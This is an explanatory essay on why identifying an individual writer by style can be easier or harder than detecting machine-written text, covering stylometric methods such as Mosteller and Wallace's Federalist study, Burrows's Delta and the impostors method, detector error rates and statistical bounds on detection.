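# Why attributing text to an individual can be easier than detecting machine authorship

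## The two questions and what "easier" means

Authorship analysis tries to determine where a text came from, using the text itself as evidence. Until recently the possible sources were all people. Now that language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also write, a reader may ask whether a person wrote a text at all, as well as which person did. A simple argument for why identifying the person is easier is that one writer is a narrow and fairly consistent source, while "human" and "machine" each include a great many sources. Whether the argument holds depends on which questions one compares and what one means by "easier".

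### Five questions about one text

Suppose an unsigned complaint of 600 words appears on a company's message board. A reader might ask:

- which of five employees wrote it;
- whether one particular employee, say Dana, wrote it;
- who wrote it, with no list of suspects;
- whether a person or a language model wrote it;
- which language model wrote it, if one did.

The question about the five employees is a problem of authorship attribution, which means deciding which of several candidates wrote a text. The analyst compares the complaint with a reference sample from each candidate (text known to be by that person) and looks for the closest match. The usual tool is stylometry, which measures writing style through features such as the frequencies of common words or letter sequences.

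Much then depends on whether the list is complete. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) calls attribution closed-set when the true author is always among the candidates, and open-set when the author may be someone else, which the method must then detect. A closed-set program can't detect this. Stolerman, Overdorf and colleagues (2014) point out in *Breaking the Closed-World Assumption in Stylometric Authorship Attribution* that it always outputs a name from the list, which is merely the "least-worst" choice if the real author is missing. If a sixth employee wrote the complaint, the program will still name one of the five, and may give that name a high probability, because the probabilities only compare the five with one another.

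Asking about Dana alone is authorship verification, which means deciding whether one given source, rather than anyone else, wrote a text. This is generally harder than attribution, even though there is only one suspect, because the analyst has examples of only one class, Dana's writing (Koppel and Schler, *Authorship Verification as a One-Class Classification Problem*). The other class is everything Dana did not write, and Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2025) note in *The Two Paradigms of LLM Detection* that nobody can feasibly collect a representative sample of it. An analyst could gather some writing by other people, label it "not Dana" and treat the problem as attribution between two candidates. Stolerman and colleagues reject this approach because a match with Dana would mean only that the complaint is closer to Dana's style than to the other writing gathered.

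Without a list of candidates, the task becomes open-world identification. Older methods could only approximate this with a very long list. *Computational methods in authorship attribution* (2009) calls that the needle-in-a-haystack problem, with many thousands of candidates and perhaps very little writing from each. When there are no candidates, it attempts only profiling, which means inferring demographic or psychological facts about the writer. *AuthBench* (2026) describes much recent attribution work as searching a pool of documents for others by the same author. The newest language models don't need a pool. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that they can often name a writer from one text when their training data probably included enough of that person's writing.

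Machine-text detection is deciding whether a person or a language model wrote a text, and model attribution is deciding which model, model family or laboratory a machine-written text came from. Uchendu, Le and colleagues (2020) made an early comparison of these problems in *Authorship Attribution for Neural Text Generation*, using one human source and eight text generators. They tested whether classifiers could tell if two texts came from the same method, whether a text was human or machine-written, and which of several generators had produced it. Most generators of the time wrote so unlike people that all three problems were fairly easy, but classifiers often misclassified text from three of the better ones, including GPT-2.

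Employers and teachers want an answer to a slightly different question from any of these. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, separates the source of a text from authentication (what connects this work to this person?) and from compliance (did the writer keep to the rules?). A student can undoubtedly be the author of an essay and still have used forbidden help. Style is evidence about the source, but conclusions about authentication or compliance need further evidence.

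### How a language model produces text

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. After "The meeting was", the word "cancelled" might get a probability of 0.2, "long" 0.05, and "purple" almost 0. Settings such as temperature raise or lower the chance of drawing an unlikely token.

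A model with a fixed prompt and fixed settings therefore assigns a definite probability to any text, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it. Nobody can calculate this probability for Dana. But as Schnell notes, a different model version, system instruction, sampling setting or round of later revision gives a different distribution of texts, so even one named model is several sources in practice.

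### Counting the errors

Schnell considers a detector that catches 95% of machine-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. Suppose a school runs it on 10,000 essays, 100 of them machine-written.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Human-written | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of machine texts that the detector flags, here 95 out of 100. The false positive rate is the share of human texts that it flags, here 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. The share of flags that are correct depends on both rates and on how common machine text is among the essays. In this case, only 95 of the 590 flags are correct, about 16%. If half the essays were machine-written, 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

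The same arithmetic applies when verifying whether Dana wrote a text, and the results can be worse than for machine detection. A test with a 5% false positive rate, run on one text from each of 1,000 other people, would attribute about 50 of those texts to Dana.

Most detectors give a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a text is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more machine text but also wrongly flags more human text. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. For example, if three machine texts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three human texts score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the machine text scores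 higher in eight of the nine pairings, so the AUROC is about 0.89. But any threshold low enough to catch the machine text at 0.4 also flags the human text at 0.7.

Bevendorff and colleagues object to reporting only this number, because it hides the trade-off and, without a fixed threshold, can amount to "wishful thinking". Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose that users first limit the harm by setting a cap, say a false positive rate of at most 0.5%, and then compare detectors on how much machine text they still catch under it.

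Closed-set attribution is measured by accuracy, which is hard to compare with the other measures. Koppel, Schler and Argamon (2013), in *Authorship Attribution*, assigned blog posts to twenty bloggers with an accuracy of around 80% or better, where random guessing would get 5%. On an even mixture of human and machine texts, random guessing gets 50%, so 80% accuracy there would reflect much less information extracted from the text. A user who only needs the right answer, however, is wrong equally often in both cases.

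Accuracy also changes when a method may decline to answer. Koppel and colleagues tested a method that could return "Don't Know" when choosing among 1,000 candidates. It was right in 93.2% of the answers it gave, but its recall was only 39.3%.

### The claim in four steps

Written out as an argument, the case for the individual being easier runs like this:

1. A person writes in a fairly consistent way.
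2. People differ from one another in how they write.
3. "Human" covers everybody who writes, and "machine" covers many models, each working from many prompts.
4. So the line between human and machine is harder to draw than the line around one person.

Christopher Penn, a marketing writer, gives an everyday version of this distinction in *Why Detecting "AI Writing Style" Is As Useless As Trying to Spot "Men's Writing"*. He argues that he has a recognisable style and so does each individual model, but that "AI writing" in general has no more of a style than men's writing does.

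Researchers broadly accept the steps about people, with reservations. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) reports a consensus that individuals write differently. It describes consistency as the recurrence of certain patterns at a relatively stable frequency, but adds that this consistency is not absolute. For example, Koppel and colleagues used only 250 common words to distinguish Nathaniel Hawthorne's *The House of the Seven Gables* from his other work with more than 98% accuracy. A few words accounted for most of the difference from *The Scarlet Letter*, including "she", which is more frequent in *Gables*, and "he", which is more frequent in *The Scarlet Letter*.

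For the third step, Schnell gives the examples of a mathematician proving a lemma, a schoolchild in an examination and a scientist writing carefully in a second language, whose texts are hardly samples from one stable source. Bevendorff and colleagues show why this is a problem for a detector. Suppose a program is trained to distinguish one writer, A, from a language model, and is then given a text by another person, B. It must label the text as either A's or the model's, and if it chooses the model, it has falsely accused B. Adding B's writing to the training data corrects that error, but the program could still make the same mistake with another new writer. They argue that this correction can't be repeated forever, because there are always more people and more models.

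Pangram's *When Will AI Become Undetectable?* (2026) disputes the machine half of the third step. Pangram sells a detector, so it has a commercial interest in the question. The post argues that a model, however sophisticated, "is still a single author", and a constrained one, because its makers train it to be helpful, clear and readable. If similar training gives text from the many models and prompts similar features, "machine" may be a much narrower class than the third step assumes.

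The conclusion has a weakness even if the premises are true. A class can be very broad and still easy to recognise. Handwriting and print both vary enormously, for example, but people seldom confuse them. A line is hard to draw when the two sides overlap, and the four steps establish only variety. The difference between variety and overlap matters a good deal once the argument takes mathematical form. Drawing a line around one person is also verification, which means separating that person from everybody else. The argument relies on "human" being an unmanageable mixture, yet its easy case involves nearly the same mixture. It avoids this problem only where a short, complete list of suspects excludes everybody else.

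### Three things "easier" can mean

The most obvious meaning of "easier" is fewer errors on the same text. The text needs to be the same because studies of attribution have often used blogs, novels and emails, while studies of detection have tended to use news and student essays. Bevendorff and colleagues found that the student essays in one collection had much less varied letter sequences than news articles, so much less that a detector relying on that measure and trained only on the news would mistake the essays for machine writing. A gap between two published accuracies may therefore come from the texts rather than the tasks. Desai and colleagues avoid part of this problem by giving the same models nearly the same prompt for both questions.

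"Easier" can also mean needing a shorter disputed text or fewer reference samples. Koppel and colleagues gave their many-candidates method 500 words of disputed text and 2,000 known words from each blogger. Stolerman and colleagues worked with at least 6,500 words from each of 45 authors. A machine-text detector needs no writing samples from the suspect, which is an advantage when the suspect is a stranger, but someone must first train it on a large collection of human and machine text.

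The length of disputed text needed depends on the method. Bevendorff and colleagues used one crude measure, the variety of three-letter sequences, and found that human and machine averages separated clearly only after about 2,000 characters, or some 350 words. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram's detector largely kept its performance on passages under 50 words. Unlike a detective, a teacher already has a term's worth of each student's work. In *Human-AI Collaboration or Academic Misconduct?*, Oliveira, Mohoni and colleagues (2025) compare a submission with the same student's earlier writing.

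"Easier" can also mean that a result lasts. A person's style drifts over the years, as Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge, and a writer can change it on purpose. Stolerman and colleagues report that traditional attribution falls to near chance against authors who do. Laboratories replace their models every few months. When Bevendorff and colleagues trained simple detectors on the output of various model families, those that had not seen texts from o1, an OpenAI model released in 2024, almost entirely failed to recognise them, while a detector trained on o1's own texts recognised them without difficulty. Schnell observes that human writing also changes as people adapt to the tools they use. A two-year-old reference sample of Dana's prose may have aged better than a detector from the same time, but only if Dana has not started drafting with a chatbot since.

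### Which pair of tasks

The comparison favours attribution most when the author must be one of five employees and the detector must cover all human and machine writing. The analyst then only has to tell apart five narrow sources, each with a good reference sample. If Dana is the only suspect, the advantage shrinks, because the alternative is everybody else. With no suspects at all, the comparison favours detection, which has two possible answers, while identification has as many as there are writers. Desai and colleagues call naming a person "far more open-ended" than naming the laboratory behind a machine's text.

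Tests on machine-generated text show that a single source can be harder to identify than a broad class. In *OpenTuringBench* (2025), methods based on simple statistical measures of a text were worse at identifying which model wrote it than at telling human from machine writing. The best of them had an F1 score of 0.343 at identifying the model, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong attributions and missed ones. *OpenTuringBench* attributes this gap to models differing far more plainly from people than from one another. Its own trained detector scored 0.996 on the same task, so the models did differ in detectable ways that the simpler methods missed.

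## How writing style identifies a person

The first two steps of the argument are that a person writes fairly consistently and that people write differently from one another. Both steps concern only human writers. Researchers had tested them for decades, mostly by counting small, common words, before language models could write convincingly.

### Why common words carry identity

Function words, such as "the", "of" and "but", hold sentences together and mean little on their own, whereas content words, such as "invoice", carry the subject matter. Kestemont (2014), in *Function Words in Authorship Attribution*, explains why analysts prefer function words. Everybody writing in the same language and period has to use them, so an analyst can compare any two texts from that language and period. Function words also make up over half the words in daily speech, despite being less than 0.04% of our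 vocabulary. A 600-word complaint might contain "the" more than thirty times and "invoice" only once. The rate of "the" also depends little on the subject of the complaint.

Many researchers add that writers use these words without thinking, which would make the habit hard to fake, but the evidence for this is fairly thin. In psychology experiments, most people asked to count the letter "f" in a sentence miss some of those in "of", and many fail to notice the repeated word in "Paris in the the spring". But as Kestemont points out, those experiments test readers, and writers may be more deliberate. A better argument is that a forger would first notice and copy an author's rare and striking expressions, which scholars used to list when comparing texts.

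Analysts also count character n-grams, which are sequences of n characters, usually including spaces. The three-character sequences in "the cat" are "the", "he_", "e_c", "_ca" and "cat", with the underscore standing for a space. These sequences capture function words, word endings and many other features. A text contains more of them than of whole words, which may partly explain why they have generally performed best. They are particularly useful in languages such as Latin and Polish, where word endings express much of the grammar that English expresses with separate small words. But many n-grams come from content words, so their counts also reflect the topic.

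Any one of these habits reveals very little. *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012) gives the example of "since" and "because", which are nearly interchangeable but which people use in different proportions. Comparing the two rates typically gives less than one bit of information about the writer, and one bit halves a list of equally likely suspects. Picking one person out of 20 takes about 4.3 bits, and one out of 100,000 takes about 16.6, so an analyst has to combine many weak clues.

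### The Federalist papers

*Inference in an Authorship Problem* (Mosteller and Wallace, 1963) showed how to identify a writer by style. In 1787 and 1788, Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay anonymously published 77 newspaper essays urging New York to ratify the US Constitution. Historians agreed on who wrote most of them but disputed whether Hamilton or Madison wrote twelve of them. The two men wrote very much alike, with sentences averaging 34.55 words for Hamilton and 34.59 for Madison.

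Hamilton and Madison differed more in their use of function words. Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words, and Madison about once per six thousand. Each man's use of "war" varied greatly with the subject, so Mosteller and Wallace considered such words dangerous as evidence of authorship. They began their main study with 165 words and kept 30.

For each word, Mosteller and Wallace calculated the probability of its count in a disputed essay if Hamilton had written it, and divided that by the probability if Madison had. The result is the likelihood ratio. In the simplest version, the counts follow a Poisson distribution, which describes how often a rare event happens given its average rate. If the word's expected count in the essay is H for Hamilton and M for Madison, and it occurs x times, the ratio is (H/M)^x × e^(M−H).

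Mosteller and Wallace illustrate this with an imaginary 2,000-word essay containing "also" four times, "an" seven times and "because" not at all.

| Word | Expected from Hamilton | Expected from Madison | Found | Likelihood ratio, Hamilton to Madison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| also | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 0.103 |
| an | 12 | 9 | 7 | 0.373 |
| because | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1.11 |

For "also", the calculation is (0.5/1)^4 × e^0.5, or 0.0625 × 1.649. If the words are independent, the three ratios multiply to about 0.042, so these counts are about 24 times more probable if Madison is the author. By Bayes' theorem, readers should multiply their prior odds on Madison by 24. Someone who was undecided should now favour Madison by 24 to 1, while someone who was 999 to 1 sure of Hamilton should still favour Hamilton by about 42 to 1.

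The real study estimated the rates from about 94,000 words by Hamilton and 114,000 by Madison. It also used a second distribution, the negative binomial, which allows a writer's rate to change from one essay to the next. For one Hamilton essay, the simpler Poisson model inflated the odds by a factor of 22,000. In a separate, cruder analysis, Mosteller and Wallace chose their words using about half of the essays of known authorship, then tested them on the other 48 and attributed all of them correctly.

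The main study gave all twelve disputed essays to Madison. The weakest odds in his favor, after corrections, were 80 to 1 for No. 55, and the next weakest were 800 to 1. Mosteller and Wallace warned that odds of even thousands to one might be "a bit extreme", because the model doesn't account for blunders in the calculation or the possibility that one man heavily revised the other's draft. To their surprise, the most useful group of words was a very ordinary one: "to", "this", "there", "on", "of", "by", "an" and "also".

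The conditions for attribution were nearly ideal because there were only two candidates, one of them was almost certainly the author, and each had left a large sample of political prose.

### Burrows's Delta

John Burrows introduced a simpler method, Delta, in 2002, and it works with any number of candidates. According to *More than Word Frequencies* (2012), it originally used the 150 most frequent words; *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026) gives 50 to 500 as the usual range. The procedure is:

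1. For each word, find its average rate across the whole collection of texts, and its standard deviation, a measure of how much the rate usually varies.
2. Convert every rate to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average.
3. For each candidate, take the difference between the candidate's z-score and the disputed text's on every word, ignoring the sign.
4. Average these differences. The result is Delta, and the candidate with the smallest Delta is the likeliest author.

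Suppose the 600-word complaint could be by Dana or by a colleague, Lee. The invented figures below are counts per 600 words, with z-scores in brackets.

| Word | Average | Standard deviation | Complaint | Dana | Lee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 36 | 4 | 34 (−0.5) | 40 (+1) | 32 (−1) |
| but | 3 | 1 | 4 (+1) | 4.5 (+1.5) | 2 (−1) |
| which | 2 | 1 | 3 (+1) | 2.5 (+0.5) | 1 (−1) |

Dana's z-scores differ from the complaint's by 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so Dana's Delta is 0.83. Lee's differ by 0.5, 2 and 2, so Lee's Delta is 1.5. Dana's is lower, so the method attributes the complaint to Dana. Raw counts would have given the opposite answer, since Dana's differ from the complaint's by 7 in total and Lee's by 6. Almost all of Dana's 7 comes from "the", whose count varies by several from text to text. Z-scores reduce the influence of very frequent words, which is the reason *Automatic Authorship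 Attribution in the Work of Tirso de Molina* (2023) gives for using them.

The example also shows why short texts are hard to attribute. One more "which" in the complaint would move that z-score by a whole point. Such chance variations tend to cancel out when the comparison uses hundreds of words and a longer text.

Researchers still use and modify Delta. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) removes pronouns and words that appear in too few of the texts, so that the subject of any one book doesn't affect the comparison. In *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, Pronin and Kazartsev (2026) tested new distance measures on literature in English, German, French and Russian. One of the measures consistently matched or beat Burrows's original. Pronin and Kazartsev also split each Delta into contributions from individual words, so that a reader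 can check which words produced the match.

Like any closed-set method, Delta will still pick Dana or Lee if neither of them wrote the complaint.

### When the author may not be on the list

Verification needs some way to decide whether a match is close enough. Training a program to tell the suspect's known writing from the disputed text gives poor evidence that the two have different authors, even if the program succeeds, because two books by the same person are also easy to separate, as Hawthorne's were.

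Koppel, Schler and Bonchek-Dokow (2007), in *Measuring Differentiability*, based a method called unmasking on this failure. They cut the disputed book and the suspected author's known work into passages of at least 500 words and trained a program to separate the two sets using 250 common words. Then they repeatedly removed the three words most strongly associated with each set and retrained the program. If the same person wrote both, a few words account for most of the difference, so accuracy soon collapses. If different people wrote them, the differences are spread over many words and accuracy declines slowly.

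Unmasking was tested on 21 books by ten authors, with each pairing of a book and an author treated as a separate case. It recognised 19 of the 20 true pairings and rejected 181 of the 189 false ones, for an overall accuracy of 95.7%. A program trained only on the suspect's own writing recognised 6 of the 20 true pairings. But unmasking needs book-length texts, so it does not work on anything as short as an office complaint.

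For short texts, the usual approach is the impostors method, which Koppel and Yaron Winter developed. It asks whether the disputed text resembles the suspect's writing more than it resembles similar writing by other people, and whether this remains true when the analyst changes the features. Koppel and colleagues described a version in 2013 that compares two 500-word blog posts, X and Y:

1. From a large collection, find the 250 posts most similar to Y, and pick 25 of them at random as impostors.
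2. Choose a random subset of the features, here four-character sequences, and see which of the 26 texts is closest to X.
3. Repeat this 100 times with different subsets.
4. If Y is the closest at least 11 times, conclude that the same person wrote X and Y.

If all 26 texts matched X equally well, Y would be the closest about 4% of the time. A stranger's post may resemble X on one set of features, but it is unlikely to do so repeatedly. The method correctly classified 87.3% of 1,000 pairs of texts, of which half were pairs by the same author and half were pairs by two different authors.

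*Authorship verification with the package stylo* (Eder, 2018) demonstrates the method on *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a crime novel J. K. Rowling published as Robert Galbraith. On a scale from 0 to 1, Rowling scored 1, the thriller writer Harlan Coben 0.34, and C. S. Lewis and J. R. R. Tolkien 0. Eder advises against giving a verdict on scores in a middle range, which must be calculated for each collection. For a set of novels from the American South, that range was 0.43 to 0.55.

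Nagy warns in *Bootstrap Distance Imposters* that these scores are not probabilities, because they depend on the length of the texts and on how well the impostors match. Nagy's version also records how much closer the suspect's writing is to the disputed text than the nearest impostor's is. If these differences centre on zero, the disputed text may resemble neither, which hints that someone else wrote it.

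Results depend heavily on the choice of impostors. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) reports that performance fell almost to chance, at 0.54, when the impostor texts were business emails or academic articles instead of texts in the right genre. A test of Dana would therefore need complaints by other employees. Even a pool like that cannot represent everybody else. In their 2007 study, Koppel and colleagues found that a cruder line-up of impostors wrongly accepted 64 of the 189 false pairings. When they required the line-up and unmasking to agree, they eliminated every false match and still recognised 18 of the 20 true ones.

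The newest of these methods lets a neural network find the features. *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, Chen and Shu, 2024) describes how the network converts each text into a list of numbers called a style embedding. It is trained on many texts by known authors to give texts by the same person more similar embeddings than texts by different people. An analyst can then embed the complaint and Dana's emails and check whether the distance between the embeddings is below a threshold. It is hard to tell which habits produced a match, and the networks often do worse on kinds of text unlike their training data. For example, if each author in the training data writes about one subject, the network can do well in training by recognising subjects rather than style. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that large and topically varied training sets are crucial for avoiding this.

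The PAN competitions, a series of public contests in text analysis, have compared these approaches. Seidman (2013), in *Authorship verification using the impostors method*, came first overall in 2013, and *Authorship Verification based on Compression-Models* (2017) notes that impostors methods also led in 2014. By 2021 the organisers supplied up to 176,000 pairs of English fan fiction texts for training, and complex neural networks dominated. That year's winner used a Siamese network, which processes both texts in the same way and compares the results.

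Older methods still performed fairly well, though. Nagy later ran impostors methods on 1,000 problems from the 2021 data. One version had an AUROC of 0.95 and left 120 of the problems unanswered, and about 97% of its "same author" verdicts were correct. On the 2014 problems, a very similar version scored 0.95 for Dutch essays, 0.67 for English novels and only 0.59 for Dutch reviews. Scores vary so much between sets of texts that a single accuracy figure for "authorship verification" would mean very little.

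### More candidates, shorter texts and other genres

Older experiments show roughly how closed-set attribution changes as the number of candidates grows. In the table, the results for up to 10,000 candidates come from the 2013 paper by Koppel and colleagues. The results for 100,000 come from *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification* (Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues, 2012), as reported in the team's own account of the study, *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?*

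| Candidates | Disputed text | First guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 email correspondents | one email, sometimes a single word | 83.6% |
| 9 literary authors | 500 words from another book | 86.3% |
| 20 bloggers | one post, about 250 words on average | 86.1% |
| 10,000 bloggers | 500 words | 46% |
| 100,000 blogs | three posts | 20% |
| 100,000 blogs | another blog by the same person | about 12% |

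For the three smallest groups, the table gives the best result among several combinations of features and learning methods. Choosing between two candidates was no easier than choosing among twenty in these tests, probably because some of the emails were so short. With plenty of text, accuracy for two candidates is close to 100%.

Even the larger tests did far better than guessing, which would be right once in 10,000 or 100,000 tries. Accuracy falls as the list grows because each added candidate may happen to write like the author. Suppose one stranger in 1,000 matches the complaint better than Dana does. Among five employees, Dana will almost always come first, but among 100,000 people about 100 will rank above Dana.

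The drop from 46% to 20% is also partly due to the different features the two studies used. Narayanan and colleagues deliberately chose features with little connection to topic, such as function words and grammatical structure, while the test with 10,000 bloggers used four-character sequences, which can reflect a blogger's favourite subjects.

In the larger study, accuracy rose to 30–35% when a blogger had 40 to 50 labelled posts instead of the average 20. When the program was allowed to decline to answer, over 80% of the answers it gave could be right, and it still correctly named about 10% of all the bloggers. The true author was among the top 20 guesses in 35% of cases, so style can sometimes narrow a search among 100,000 people to a shortlist, which an investigator could combine with other evidence, such as login times.

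The last row of the table is the more realistic test of anonymity, since someone hiding their identity may well be writing in a new setting. The researchers used Google profiles to find about 2,000 pairs of blogs with the same owner, then tried to match one blog in each pair to the other among all 100,000. They succeeded about 12% of the time. All these figures are now out of date, and frontier language models can sometimes name a writer without any reference sample.

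### Topic mistaken for style

A program that seems to recognise Dana's style may only be detecting that Dana often writes about parking. Mosteller and Wallace's data show how easily this can happen. On the essays they used to select words for their test, "upon" separated Hamilton's writing from Madison's by 3.3 standard deviations, and a group of more meaningful words did nearly as well, at 2.7. On other essays, the separation rose to 3.8 for "upon" but fell to 0.9 for the meaningful words. For a group they had judged still more dependent on topic, it fell from 1.3 to 0.3.

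Kestemont cites several studies in which pronouns and other function words also varied with genre, narrative perspective or even topic, so many analysts delete the pronouns.

There is good evidence, however, that a change of author affects more of a text's wording than a change of topic. In a 2007 study, Koppel and colleagues used legal opinions by three rabbis, each of whom had written about ritual, business and family law. A program could tell the rabbis apart when they wrote on the same topic, and it kept doing so as the words that best distinguished them were removed. When it had to tell one rabbi's opinions on one topic from his opinions on the others, removing the most useful words made it less accurate. But each rabbi had left dozens or hundreds of opinions on every topic, and a single complaint provides much less text.

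### Writers who change

Changing genre is a harder test than changing topic because it can alter tone, sentence structure and the relation to the reader together. In the Galbraith case, Rowling still scored 1 on a crime novel, although she was best known for children's fantasy. The only other candidate above zero was Coben, the one thriller writer in the group, so genre may have affected the scores. But Eder also mentions that *In Cold Blood*, Truman Capote's account of a real murder case, is hard to link to Capote by style. Together with the drop from 20% to 12% for bloggers, these cases suggest that a writer's habits become weaker when the genre changes but don't disappear.

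The evidence on change over time is more limited. Mosteller and Wallace found that their method worked on writing spread over 25 years, which supports the first premise, but only for two statesmen who wrote political prose throughout. Huang and colleagues still list changes in style over time as an open problem. A sensible precaution for Dana would be to use a reference sample from about the same date as the complaint.

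Some writers change their style on purpose. The 100,000-blog study concluded that doing this by hand appeared to be enough to defeat its methods, in line with the near-chance results that Stolerman and colleagues reported. Koppel and colleagues described a counterexample in 2007. Ben Ish Chai, a leading rabbi in nineteenth-century Baghdad, said he had found a collection of 524 legal opinions in an archive, but historians believe he wrote them himself. The most obvious difference from his acknowledged work was a different standard sign-off, which unmasking removed early on. The remaining differences then shrank much faster for him than for four other rabbis of the time. However, the method had a whole collection to analyze, and no confession confirms that he wrote it.

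*Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) tested texts from language models that had been told to imitate particular people. Verification methods, including a version with 100 impostors, still worked. Impersonating someone is plausibly harder than hiding one's own style, because Dana can hide by moving away from Dana's own habits in any direction, but to pass as Lee, Dana would have to match many small habits that probably neither of them has noticed.

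### Writers who are alike, and writers who collaborate

The second premise, that people differ, is weakest among people who imitate the same writing or share a background. The English novels in the 2014 PAN competition were horror stories in the style of H. P. Lovecraft, which was so pervasive that their authors were hard to tell apart. Every entrant struggled with them. One of Nagy's versions made no false matches on these novels, but its scores imply that it recognised only about 8% of the true matches among the problems it answered. Unmasking, used on its own, attributed *The Professor* to Charlotte Brontë but also to each of her sisters. Five employees who have spent years answering customers from the same templates might be similarly hard to tell apart.

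Collaboration causes a different difficulty, because choosing between Hamilton and Madison means assuming that one of them wrote the whole text. Three Federalist papers, separate from the twelve disputed ones, were joint work. Mosteller and Wallace concluded that Madison wrote most of Nos. 18 and 19, but No. 20 puzzled them. Madison's notes suggested that he had borrowed much of it from Sir William Temple, an earlier writer, so Temple's words may have weakened the evidence for Madison. They also considered whether Hamilton had drafted the disputed essays and Madison had rewritten them. They thought this unlikely, partly because Madison would have had to revise the drafts enormously to bring so many word rates into line with his own.

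Koppel and colleagues noted in 2013 that programs could already split some multi-author documents by author. But Huang and colleagues consider collaborative writing an unsolved problem, because blending several people's styles obscures what each person contributed.

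## The statistical argument, premise by premise

People write fairly consistently and differently from one another, at least in long texts of the same genre. Whether that makes a person easier to identify than a machine depends on how much the sources overlap, which the four-step argument leaves out. Statisticians have a standard measure of overlap, and much of the dispute over whether anyone can reliably detect machine text is about that measure.

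### Measuring overlap

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources give to any set of texts. It is 0 for identical sources and 1 for sources that never produce the same text. Suppose Dana and a language model each open a complaint in one of three ways, with these invented probabilities:

| Opening | Dana | Model |
|---|---|---|
| "Hi all" | 0.5 | 0.3 |
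| No greeting | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| "I am writing to" | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The largest gap is for "I am writing to", which has a probability of 0.5 for the model and 0.1 for Dana, so the distance is 0.4. Half the sum of the three absolute differences is also 0.4.

If Dana and the model are equally likely to have written a text, a reader who sees only the opening can do no better than to guess the source that uses it more often. This guess is wrong when the other source wrote the text, which happens with probability (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1)/2, or 30%. Schnell gives the general rule that, at even odds, the smallest possible error rate is (1 − TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance. Better software can approach this limit but can't go below it.

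Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a matching limit on the AUROC:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

A detector flags a set of texts, and the two sources' probabilities for any set differ by at most TV. The true positive rate can therefore exceed the false positive rate by at most TV. The formula above gives the area under the highest ROC curve within this limit.

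| Distance | Smallest error rate at even odds | Highest possible AUROC | Most machine text caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 0.995 | 91% |

A school that wants to catch 90% of machine text while wrongly flagging only 1% of human text needs the distance to be at least 0.89. The formula gives only an upper limit on AUROC. In the example of the three openings, that limit is 0.82, but the best possible detector reaches 0.71.

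To conclude from the bound that detection is getting harder, Sadasivan and colleagues also need to assume that more advanced models come closer to human text. They find this intuitive but admit that it is very hard to check, because nobody can estimate the true distance well from a limited sample. In their experiments with small networks trained on artificial three-token sequences, and with four sizes of GPT-2, the larger models came closer to the text they were imitating. To make the GPT-2 calculation manageable, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups, which hides every difference within a group. GPT-2 dates from 2019, before companies trained models to be helpful assistants, so the trend may not hold for chatbots.

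A detector that works provides evidence about the distance. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, notes that an accuracy of *a* on an even mixture of texts implies a distance of at least 2*a* − 1. An accuracy of 90% therefore implies a distance of at least 0.8 for texts of that kind. A detector's failure is much weaker evidence, since a better detector might succeed.

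The bound also applies to attribution. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that it holds for any two distributions, one of which could be a single person's writing. It limits an analyst choosing between Dana and Lee in the same way that it limits a machine-text detector. If attribution is easier, this must be because two people's writing differs more than a person's and a model's, or because the analyst has fewer alternatives to rule out.

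### One text or many

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the bound is too pessimistic when several texts come from the same source. With *n* independent texts, the distance is roughly 1 − e^(−*nC*), where *C* is the Chernoff information, a constant that is zero only if the two sources are identical. The distance therefore approaches 1 exponentially fast as *n* grows.

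The three openings show why. In 20 complaints, "I am writing to" should appear about twice if Dana wrote them and about ten times if the model did. A reader who attributes the batch to the model whenever the phrase appears six or more times will be wrong about 1% of the time for Dana's batches and 2% for the model's, compared with 30% for the best guess from a single complaint.

The proof by Chakraborty and colleagues uses the same kind of counting. If the distance for one text is *d*, the distance for *n* texts is at least 1 − 2e^(−*nd*²/2). For *d* = 0.1, about 600 texts guarantee a distance of at least 0.9. For *d* = 0.05, it takes about 2,400, because halving *d* quadruples the number of texts needed.

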